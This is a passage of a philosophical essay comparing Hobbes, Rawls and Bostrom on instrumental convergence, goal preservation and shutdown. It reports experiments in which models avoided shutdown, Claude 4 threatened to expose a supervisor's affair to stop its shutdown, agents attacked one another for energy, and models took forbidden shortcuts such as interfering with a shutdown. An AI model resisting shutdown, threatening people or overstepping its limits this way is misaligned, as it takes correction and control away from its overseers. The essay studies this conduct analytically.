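Random desires can therefore favor acquiring resources, as the critic says, but Gallow is right to resist the conclusion that nearly all of them must. The agents that refuse the money are mostly those that happen to give high ratings to worlds in which they never had it. This result depends heavily on Gallow's condition that we can't infer anything about one rating from another. Under that condition, knowing how much an agent likes a finished bridge wouldn't help us predict how much it would like the same bridge built with borrowed steel. Real agents are unlikely to have desires this disconnected, and an agent that rates similar worlds more alike is more likely to take the money.

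### Training and the random draw

None of these calculations is about a trained machine. Gallow mentions the worry that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside, granting for the sake of argument that without careful planning we should treat the agent's desires as a random draw.

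Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not establish this, because goals can all be possible without being equally probable. A printed page could contain almost any arrangement of letters, but we do not expect a random one when we open a book.

Training could move the probabilities in either direction. If developers train the agent in the five-prize example so that it has a 90 percent chance of liking the first prize best, its chance of waiting falls from 80 percent to 10 percent. If they instead reward it mainly for long projects that need a lot of preparation, it may be even more likely to wait than a random agent. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind or stockpile resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

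Developers often don't know what desires their training has produced, but that doesn't by itself justify treating those desires as a random draw from all possible goals. We should instead be uncertain about which goals that kind of training tends to produce, and these may be a small and unusual selection. A random draw is still useful for showing what follows from the structure of a decision alone. To predict what real machines will do, we need evidence about the desires that training gives them, and Gallow ends by calling for such work.

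### Artificial persons

Rawls's later account excludes some people's ends from the argument for the list of primary goods, but it may include beings that are not human. Anyone with the two moral powers counts as a full member of society in questions of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system could in principle be a person in Rawls's sense without being sentient.

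Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current system qualifies as an artificial person, or that the required powers, a stable sense of justice and a conception of the good, will appear on their own as systems improve. They think that if artificial persons ever exist, it will probably be because engineers deliberately built them to have these powers. They base their case on *Political Liberalism*, and expect that some of their arguments would fail under the account in *A Theory of Justice*.

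Rawls calls persons "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning roughly that their claims count because persons make them. In his just society, the claims citizens can properly make on one another are claims to primary goods. If an AI system were a person, it would therefore seem to have a claim to these goods, which raises the question of whether they would benefit it.

An artificial person could use income to buy electricity, computing time or other people's help with its projects. Freedom of thought would also be useful, since it could not revise its conception of the good if its owner could punish it for doing so or rewrite its goals. Free movement is less obviously useful to a program that can run in several places at once, but the freedom to choose its work would be useful to it in much the same way as to anyone else.

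Rawls's case for self-respect is harder to extend to AI agents, because it depends partly on the fact that human beings lose heart when nobody appreciates them. Engineers might build a system that had both moral powers but pursued its plans just as steadily whatever anyone thought of it. Such a system could get little from the social bases of self-respect. To show that every item on his list is useful, Rawls needed facts about human beings as well as the moral powers, and he assumed those facts in 1982 as he had in 1971.

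Sharing out the goods would also be difficult. Rawls compares people by what they can expect over a complete life. If an artificial person made a thousand copies of itself overnight, it is unclear whether there would be one life to provide for or a thousand more, and whether each copy would have a claim to an equal income. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recognize that artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same person over time, what they need to keep existing, and why they would cooperate. They therefore do not want to extend human rights and duties to artificial persons unchanged. They tentatively favor recognizing such systems as persons while rethinking what persons owe one another.

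Omohundro's chess robot would not be a person on Rawls's account, because it has no sense of justice. Giving it one would not be enough, because a person must also be able to revise a conception of the good, and a robot that could never want anything except chess could not do that. Bostrom's thesis still covers the robot, because it could use money and electricity as well as any citizen could.

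## Whether ends stay fixed, and what survival is for

A robot that could only ever want chess is very unlike the people in *Leviathan*, who keep acquiring new desires and worry that they won't be able to satisfy them. Hobbes compares a man who looks too far ahead to Prometheus, whose liver healed each night after an eagle ate it during the day.

Rawls expects ends to change too. In *Political Liberalism* he says that citizens do not see themselves as permanently tied to their current ends. His example is Saul of Tarsus, who became the apostle Paul on the road to Damascus. In Rawls's society, a convert like Paul keeps his property and basic rights. Part of Rawls's defense of liberty of conscience is that people can be mistaken about how to live, and need room to discover this and change course. A believer certain she will never change gets the same liberty, because the parties choose principles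 without knowing what faith they hold.

For both Hobbes and Rawls, the agent's own uncertainty makes all-purpose means worth having. Bostrom's agent and each randomly generated agent in Tarsney's model are sure of what they want, and only the observer is uncertain.

### What open options are worth

Suppose an agent will value each of *k* outcomes at a number drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. If the agent learns these values before it chooses, it can take the best outcome. The chance that all *k* values fall below *x* is *x* to the power *k*, so the best outcome is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. If the agent must choose before learning the values, it can expect only 0.5, however many outcomes are open.

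| Outcomes open | Learns its ends, then chooses | Chooses, then learns its ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Rawls's citizens belong in the middle column because they know their ends by the time they spend their incomes, even though the parties who represent them choose principles without knowing those ends.

An agent that already knows it values three outcomes at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 gets 0.9 if only the first is open. Opening the other two adds nothing, so it would give up nothing to keep them open. An agent that had yet to learn its ends would give up as much as 0.25 to have three outcomes open instead of one, even though it might turn out to want the one it already had.

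Uncertain circumstances change this. Suppose each outcome has an even chance of proving impossible, and the agent finds out before it chooses. With only its favorite open, it can expect 0.45. With all three open, it can expect 0.575, because it can choose another outcome if its favorite is impossible. It could expect about 0.79 if it had three separate routes to its favorite, each with an even chance of working. Money and computing power are useful to Bostrom's agent mainly because they provide more routes to the same outcome. A chess robot guaranteed electricity and opponents would have little use for savings, but a person who loved chess and had the same guarantees might still save in case she later preferred something else.

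An observer who cannot see an agent's values will calculate the same 0.5 and 0.75, but as averages over many possible agents. One in three of those agents already has its favorite outcome when only one is open, and gains nothing from having the other two available. Thorstad raises a related objection, which he calls motivational inertness, to the theorems of Turner and his colleagues. He argues that knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't tell us much about how that agent will behave.

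He is right about any agent whose values we partly know. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's values still has to guess, and the averages are a reasonable basis for that. But the averages support a weaker kind of claim than the one in *Leviathan*. Hobbes can argue that every one of his readers has a reason to keep some means in reserve, because none of them knows what he will want in the future. A theorem about random agents shows only what proportion of them have such a reason. To show that a particular machine has one, Bostrom has to point to the obstacles it might meet, as he does in his argument about survival.

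### Guarding a goal

People and fixed-goal agents also respond differently when they expect their wants to change. A woman who expects to take up sailing when she retires may start saving for a boat. A chess robot that expected to develop a taste for sailing would try to prevent the change, because sailing would leave it less time for chess.

Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". It is the item on his list with no clear counterpart in Hobbes or Rawls. He limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will drop subgoals whenever it learns of better ones. He thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself, move between machines, and exchange memories and skills with other programs, so the survival of any one body or program may hardly matter to a software agent as long as something keeps working toward its goal.

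*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and is considering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The machine has to judge the change by its present goal, so it should choose whichever option leads to more paperclips. Usually that means keeping the goal. But suppose a more powerful machine captures it, orders it to care about ecosystems, and will allow a million paperclips if it changes and none if it doesn't. Changing the goal would then produce more paperclips. Whether the machine should give in may depend on its decision theory, since an agent that yields to threats may invite them.

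Bostrom lists several other exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a bargain. It might change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. It might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its goal might take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that deleting it would be worthwhile.

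He also observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Some even change them on purpose. A couple who don't much like children may decide to have one because they expect to come to love the child for its own sake. But people sometimes guard their ends fiercely. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who means to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but fears he will be less generous by the time he inherits it. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to.

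Intelligence alone does not make an agent preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command to replace its goal of winning with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues show that whether the program does this depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose, using invented figures, that the program expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps its goal, but only 10 if it changes it, because it will no longer care which moves it makes.

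| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic: foresees how it will play, and judges by its present goal | 60 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| Ignorant: judges by its present goal, but assumes it will play as before | 60 | 60 | Might do either |
| Hedonistic: judges by whatever goal it will then have | 60 | 100 | Changes the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results, and conclude that Omohundro's argument holds only for realistic agents. A realistic agent would try to keep its goal, which helps designers who gave it the right one. If they made a mistake, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. The hedonistic agent is dangerous in another way, because after changing its goal it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent,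 though they add that the hedonistic agent might equally not care whether anyone switched it off.

Hobbes's people have something in common with the hedonistic agent, since his definition of happiness measures a person's success at any time by what he desires at that time. If people could choose their desires, they might make themselves happy by wanting only what they already had, and the search for power after power would end. But in *Leviathan* the will is the last appetite in a person's deliberation before he acts, and in his debate with Bishop Bramhall about free will, Hobbes called it absurd to say that a man can will if he will. His people could therefore hardly make a policy of choosing their desires or fixing them in place. Rawls's citizens have some say in their ends, but an agent that guarded its ends against all revision would give up one of the interests that Rawls thinks most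 important to citizens.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals, even if doing so helps to achieve them. The paper separates means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A citizen who gives up a religion because she finds its claims false exercises ends-rationality. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold for agents with almost any ends.

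Suppose that on Monday the violinist plans to play a quartet on Friday, but on Tuesday she takes a pill that removes all her desire to play. On Friday she stays at home, but by then she no longer has the goal of playing. Before she took the pill she had the goal, but she had not yet failed to achieve it. So she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

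The obvious reply is that she acted irrationally on Tuesday, when she got rid of her desire to play while she still had the goal of playing. If she had sold her violin that day while still intending to play, we would call that irrational without waiting for Friday. She knew she would need the desire as well as the violin.

A defender of the timing argument can answer that the two cases end differently. She reaches Friday with a goal she can't achieve if she sells the violin, but without that goal if she takes the pill. Some philosophers' accounts of instrumental rationality, including John Broome's, lend this answer some support. They hold that it is instrumentally irrational only to have an end and not take the necessary means, so a person can avoid irrationality by giving up the end. For example, someone who wants to catch a train and finds that he would have to run may sensibly decide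 not to travel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the instrumentally rational person as one who "adopts suitable means to her ends". This does not settle whether her ends are those she has when she chooses or those she will have when the results arrive. I think the reply succeeds for any agent that wants something to happen later, as the violinist does. On Tuesday she wants the quartet to be played on Friday, not just to have no unfulfilled wishes by then, so the pill makes things worse by the standards she holds on Tuesday. An agent that cared only about having no unfulfilled wishes, or only about the present moment, could take the pill without going against its ends.

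The disagreement therefore depends partly on which kind of agent developers will build. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the usual argument conditionally. If an agent is fixated on maximizing its utility function and intelligent enough to foresee that an action would alter that function, it will never choose that action. Southan, discussing the timing problem online, accepts that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, as people roughly do. He objects only to deriving this from instrumental rationality, since the thesis is meant to cover machines that are nothing like us. Gallow's finding that agents with random desires tend to keep them is evidence for Bostrom's view, but it concerns what agents are likely to choose rather than what rationality requires of them, which is the subject of the timing problem.

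The timing argument also seems to imply that survival is never a means to a future goal, since dead agents have no goals. If the violinist walked off a cliff on Tuesday, she would have no goal on Friday that she was failing to achieve, yet she would plainly have neglected a means to playing the quartet. Anyone who accepts that survival can be a means to a future goal should probably accept that keeping the goal can be one too.

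### What is bad about death

In *De Cive*, Hobbes calls death the chief of natural evils and says that people avoid it by a natural impulse as strong as the one that moves a stone downward. In *Leviathan*, he says the worst feature of life without government is continual fear and danger of violent death, and he lists fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace.

Hobbes also argues that nobody can give up the right to defend himself. People give up rights voluntarily only to gain some good for themselves. Someone who let an attacker kill him could not be aiming at any such good, so even if he said he gave up the right to resist, we should not take him to have meant it. A promise not to resist force is therefore void. As evidence, Hobbes points out that armed guards lead criminals to execution, even though the criminals, as subjects, consented to the law that condemned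 them. Because subjects keep the right to defend themselves, they may refuse a sovereign's order to kill themselves or go without food.

Hobbes says in *The Elements of Law* that we have this aversion because we expect death to bring both the loss of all power and the greatest of bodily pains. The loss of power is close to Bostrom's reason for survival, since someone who has lost all power cannot get anything he wants. The pain is bad in itself, whatever else the person wants.

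Only the loss of power applies to a machine that places no value on its own existence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that survival is a useful subgoal because in nearly all futures where a system achieves its goal, it is still working at the time. This doesn't quite follow, because a system may still be running when its goal is achieved without having been needed. If ten copies of a program are looking after a reservoir and nine could manage, the tenth has almost no instrumental reason to protect itself, though a person in the same position would still be afraid to die.

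### When death would serve the agent's end

Hobbes knew that people sometimes choose to risk death or to die. He says in *Leviathan* that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge, and that it would be madness to obey a command if obedience meant eternal damnation. A martyr who expects to go to heaven still expects future goods, so his choice fits Hobbes's account fairly well. An unbeliever who dies to save her children is harder for Hobbes to explain. By 1651 he allowed that people can desire another's good, so he can describe her motive, but his argument about self-defense considers only what a person gains for himself. She might well agree not to resist her killers if they let the children go.

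Hobbes can still predict that most people will avoid death in most circumstances, while admitting exceptions where some passion or hope is stronger. In *De Homine* (1658) he grants that the pains of life can be so great that people count death among the goods.

If survival is only a means, the same goal that makes a machine protect itself will make it destroy itself when that serves the goal better. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft steered itself into an asteroid to change the asteroid's orbit. DART was far too simple to be the kind of agent Bostrom has in mind, but a superintelligent spacecraft with the same goal would have had no reason to avoid the collision. A machine could also trade away its life, which Hobbes thought no person could do. If it had a 60 percent chance of surviving to make a million paperclips, it should accept deletion in return for a reliable promise that 900,000 would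 be made.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that covers both kinds of case. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains it with an agent that can make it less likely that someone presses its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to get it pressed. Under six assumptions, one of which is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, it will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to follow from staying on. If it prefers what it expects to follow from shutdown, it will cause the pressing. Here is an example with invented numbers:

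| What the agent expects | Prevent (20% chance of shutdown) | Leave alone (50%) | Press (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 if it stays on, 5 if it shuts down | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 if it stays on, 8 if it shuts down | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Thorstad points out that survival, like the money from a bank robbery, can help with one of an agent's final goals while getting in the way of another. A hospital robot might want both to look after patients and to respect the staff's decisions. If the staff decide to switch it off, staying on might serve the first goal but would defeat the second. We cannot tell what the robot will do without knowing how much weight it gives to each goal. Thorstad also compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat what he finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop if someone asks it to.

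Experiments offer some evidence of how actual AI systems respond to their own shutdown. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance in three leading models disappeared if the instructions also explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

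A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped. These results fit better with models that were trying to finish their task, or were unsure which instruction took priority. But this was one simple task, and developers have since released much stronger models.

A machine that has finished its task may still have a reason to survive. Bostrom considers one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an undetected fault, and each round of checks finds and corrects nine in ten of the faults that remain. The chance falls to 0.1 percent, then to 0.01 percent, and never reaches zero, so a machine that maximizes expected utility has some reason to keep checking as long as nothing else would serve its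 goal better. If its designers had also given it a mild preference for saving electricity, that preference would soon outweigh the benefit of another check, and the machine would have more reason to switch itself off.

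## From being useful to being sought, and how much is enough

Checking the 32 paperclips again would make success slightly more likely, but the machine may still have more reason not to, because checking uses electricity. People pass up useful things for similar reasons. Before we can say that an agent will seek something because it would help, we need to know what the agent would give up by seeking it and what else the agent cares about.

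### The price of pursuit

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that certain things are useful for many goals with the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow calls the claim about usefulness the "convergent instrumental value thesis" and uses "instrumental convergence thesis" only for the claim that pursuing these things would be rational. He finds the claim about usefulness plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, but denies that the claim about pursuit follows from it.

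Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a teacher assigns a value of 1,000 to having a billion dollars and −5 to the ten years of work the attempt would take. If her chance of success is one in a thousand, the expected benefit is only 1, which does not make up for the work. She has good reason to keep teaching instead, even though she would gladly accept the money from a stranger.

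Defining power as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up would not show that AI agents will seek it. Gallow points out that power would then be useful to everyone, but so would birthday candles that one could have without giving anything up, and nobody predicts that robots will carry those.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would find resources and technology much less costly to acquire, and so would be more willing to pursue them. He answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is already assuming something about its desires. This is a good answer for costs such as boredom or guilt, but a weaker one for time. If a machine could do in an hour what would take the teacher ten years, it would lose only an hour for whatever else it wanted to do, and we can say this without knowing what else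 it wanted. But even an hour can be too much for a machine that wants only to deliver the milk as soon as possible.

### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds a third claim about how far the pursuit goes:

- **Goal realization.** Several things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
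- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

The argument that AI agents will disempower humanity depends on catastrophic goal pursuit. Goal realization does not establish even the weaker claim of goal pursuit, because it considers goals one at a time and most agents have several. Thorstad wants money enough to work for a salary, but his scruples would keep him from robbing a bank. Very few people seek permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

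In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would set back many final goals. For example, a robot that wants to teach children to read can't do so if there are no children left. We would have to assume that the robot's other goals outweighed this one to predict that it would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to disaster.

Thorstad describes two ways an agent's goals could be bad enough to make it accept such a loss. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. For example, an agent that rates the end of human control at minus a billion and each paperclip at one would give up human control for two billion paperclips. If it placed no value on paperclips beyond the first million, no number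 of them would be enough.

People who expect goals this bad often point to training that has gone wrong. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell imagines a machine with the task of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives tumors to every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad replies that many of the real examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. When he put Russell's plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. This is stronger evidence that the model could identify the right answer than of what a model would do if it had the means, since people can know that an act is wrong and still do it, as most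 bank robbers presumably do.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems of Turner and his colleagues do not support catastrophic goal pursuit. In their model, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with nothing after it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters Dreamland, it can never leave. By the same theorem, an agent would now enter Dreamland under most reward functions. A sophisticated machine would probably not do this, because it would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. But then the number of states was also a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown. A defender of the theorem could answer that the futures open to a working machine differ from each other more than the states in Dreamland do. That is probably true, but it is an assumption about what the machine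 values, and the theorem was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Thorstad has found a gap in these arguments, but he has not shown that catastrophic goal pursuit is false or unlikely enough to ignore.

### Hobbes and Rawls on pursuit

Hobbes asserts goal pursuit, since people in *Leviathan* act on their desire for power. His account of insecurity explains why the drawbacks of seeking power don't deter them. Someone in the state of nature who stays at home may lose everything, whereas the teacher who stays in her classroom keeps what she has. He therefore has to weigh the drawbacks of seeking power against those of not seeking it.

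Hobbes also partly supports Thorstad's third claim. In chapter 13 he says that the most reasonable way for a distrustful man to secure himself is to master as many people as he can, "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". A man who does this seeks far more power than one who hopes for a salary. But this is advice for people with no government, and Hobbes thinks they would do better to set one up.

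Rawls claims much less. In section 25 of *A Theory of Justice*, he assumes only that the parties would prefer a larger share of primary goods to a smaller one. A party gives up nothing to get the larger share, like the teacher when the stranger offers her money. That the teacher would take the money does not mean she would give up her evenings to earn more. Rawls defends the assumption by saying that nobody has to accept a larger share and that a greater liberty does not make anyone suffer.

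Gallow would dispute the point about liberty. More options take longer to think through, so a person may reasonably prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up, and having more options than other people can cause resentment. These drawbacks seem minor compared with losing freedom of conscience or the choice of an occupation.

Rawls also limits what citizens may do to get more. They agree in advance to keep their plans within the principles of justice, and he says that an interest has no value if satisfying it would require injustice. Rawls's reason for not robbing a bank therefore differs from Thorstad's. Thorstad weighs the money against his other values, so in principle a large enough sum might outweigh them. A citizen who reasons as Rawls recommends does not count the stolen money as a benefit, so no sum could outweigh her sense of justice.

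### Three reasons for wanting more

Hobbes, Rawls and Bostrom give different reasons why an agent might want more than it has, and each reason stops applying under different conditions.

Hobbes thinks people keep seeking power because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have. Suppose a family has grain worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing it to raiders each year. Each guard costs 2 a year and halves the remaining risk. The first guard saves the family 5 a year on average, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so the family should stop at two, even though it still faces a 2.5 percent risk. The search for power would be endless only if the danger kept growing, as it would if the raiders recruited more men each time the family hired a guard. A reliable government could end the search.

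Rawls's parties want more because they do not know their ends. This reason weakens once people learn what they want, or once they have enough for any plan they might turn out to have. Rawls does not think actual citizens should keep getting richer. When he discusses saving for later generations, he remarks that a good society does not need great wealth, and that beyond some point wealth is more likely to get in the way.

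Bostrom's agent wants more resources because its goal has no upper limit, though it may know exactly what it wants and be in no danger. Gallow quotes Bostrom's remark that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason, in many situations, "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources". Such a machine would stop only when getting more resources would lose it more digits than it would gain.

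How far the machine will go to get more digits depends largely on how it values each further one. If every digit counts the same, the billionth is as good a reason to build a computer as the first. If each digit is worth half as much as the one before, all the digits after the tenth are together worth less than a thousandth of the total. Both machines always prefer another digit, but only the one that values every digit equally would take a serious risk to keep going for long. Knowing that an agent's goal has no upper limit is therefore not enough to predict unlimited acquisition.

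### Boots for one mountain

The economist and political philosopher Anthony de Jasay argued in his book *The State* (1985) that Rawls had no right to assume that the parties want more than a certain amount of primary goods. In the passage, Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, he points out that Rawls describes these goods as means to a plan of life and says that the parties care very little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. De Jasay compares such a plan to climbing Piz Palü, a mountain in the Alps, for which a climber needs boots but not a second pair. If a plan either succeeds or fails, and a certain quantity of primary goods is enough for it, there is no use in having less or more than that.

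He thinks this reading would also leave the parties with nothing to choose. They would take any society that guaranteed them enough, however good their chances in other societies. If the guaranteed minimum were less than they needed, they could not consistently call it unacceptable and still prefer it to a chance of something better.

De Jasay therefore thinks we must read Rawls more loosely, as saying that people always want more primary goods but want them less intensely once they have a satisfactory amount. He adds that people must then enjoy the goods for their own sake, as they would a meal, and cannot value them merely as tools.

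This last step does not follow. A climber who knows which mountain she will climb needs only one pair of boots, but Rawls's parties do not know what their plans will be. Suppose there are ten equally likely plans, the first needing 1 unit of primary goods, the second 2, and so on up to 10, and each plan fails completely if its holder has less than it needs. Someone with 4 units has a 40 percent chance of having enough, and a fifth unit raises that to 50 percent. Every unit up to the tenth helps, even though each plan has a sharp cutoff and nobody enjoys the units themselves. An eleventh would be useless because no plan needs more than 10.

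If plans that need few units are more common than plans that need many, the early units also matter more than the later ones. Suppose half of all plans need 1 unit, a quarter need 2, an eighth need 3, and so on. The first unit raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5. This is the pattern in de Jasay's looser reading, and it comes from uncertainty alone. Many real plans can also succeed in part. De Jasay notes that Rawls treats a life plan as a set of smaller plans that people can carry out separately, so someone who has climbed one mountain may need boots for the next.

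His objection still weakens Rawls's argument somewhat. If extra goods always help a little, a party has some reason to accept a small risk of a low income for a good chance of a high one, which the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case would forbid. Rawls can answer that the parties don't know the chances and that some of the low outcomes would be intolerable, but he can't assume that they have no use for more. The objection is also stronger when applied to citizens who already know their ends, since a hermit who has everything his plan requires might reasonably refuse a second pair of boots.

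### How much money people say they want

Economics textbooks often say that people's wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this by asking 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they wanted in it. People answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* The prizes rose by factors of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every prize was equally easy to win, so that nobody would choose a smaller one because it seemed more realistic or took less work.

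Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 percent of people chose the top prize. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. People who wanted as much as they could get tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Bain adds that they were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, though they did not rank helping others higher among their values.

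These answers conflict with the idea that everyone always prefers more, even when they could have it without giving anything up. They are weaker evidence against Rawls, who allows that people may not want a larger share once they know their own ends. They also don't undermine most of Hobbes's argument, because it depends on the need to protect what one has, and people picturing an ideal life probably don't imagine anyone trying to take what they have.

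Most people have much less than $10 million, so someone who wants no more than that could still spend a lifetime trying to get richer. Bain and Bongiorno also made the prizes free, so they measured what people want, not how hard they would work or what they would give up to get it.

Economists answered the study by citing Richard Easterlin's research, which used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. The surveys asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise with income, so that people always want about two more of these goods than they have. Bain and Bongiorno went back to the full dataset of 11,865 people in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*. Bain, a psychologist, reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that many people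 had none.

A list of ten goods leaves out much of what people might want, but the surveys also asked whether people wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. Only about half wanted either. The share that wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire seems to depend partly on circumstances. Bain is defending his own work against critics. One journal editor told him that very few economists believe in literally unlimited wants.

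More money may still benefit people after they stop wanting more. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) examined several datasets, within and between countries, and found no income beyond which well-being stops rising. The relation is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of income goes with about the same increase in well-being. If higher income causes this increase, a person who chooses $10 million over $100 billion is turning down money that would increase her well-being.

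### Agents without instructions to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put AI agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a simulated world where they used up energy as they acted and died when they ran out. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but gave the agents no goal, not even survival. The agents gathered energy anyway. When they had plenty, those running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed where they were, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring.

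In another test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with little energy and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83 percent of trials. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model, so small differences mean little.

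These results only weakly support instrumental convergence, because the agents had no assigned goal that their survival could serve. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival habits from the text they were trained on. If so, the agents behaved more like Hobbes's people, who fear death for its own sake, than like Bostrom's machines.

The shutdown experiments with math problems are closer to what Bostrom had in mind, since the models had a task to finish. In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He mentions another experiment, in which Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. But Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer a general tendency from the math experiment.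 It was one study of one task, finishing the task would have hurt nobody, and the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came mostly from one of the thirteen models.

The resistance may also have come from ambiguous instructions, which would explain why clearer ones could remove it. A defender of instrumental convergence can accept this explanation, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems is treating survival as a means to its task, as Bostrom predicts. On this view, the clearer instructions gave the model a second goal that outweighed the first. But if a sentence can do this, it matters a good deal for safety, because Bostrom's argument is most worrying when nobody can add such a goal. The experiments don't show how well such instructions would work in situations their writer had not foreseen.

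### When the honest route is closed

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping an online service running when its budget was short, or finishing an analysis before the computer it ran on was due to be switched off. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget or interfering with a shutdown. Nobody told the models to take the shortcut. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

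| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

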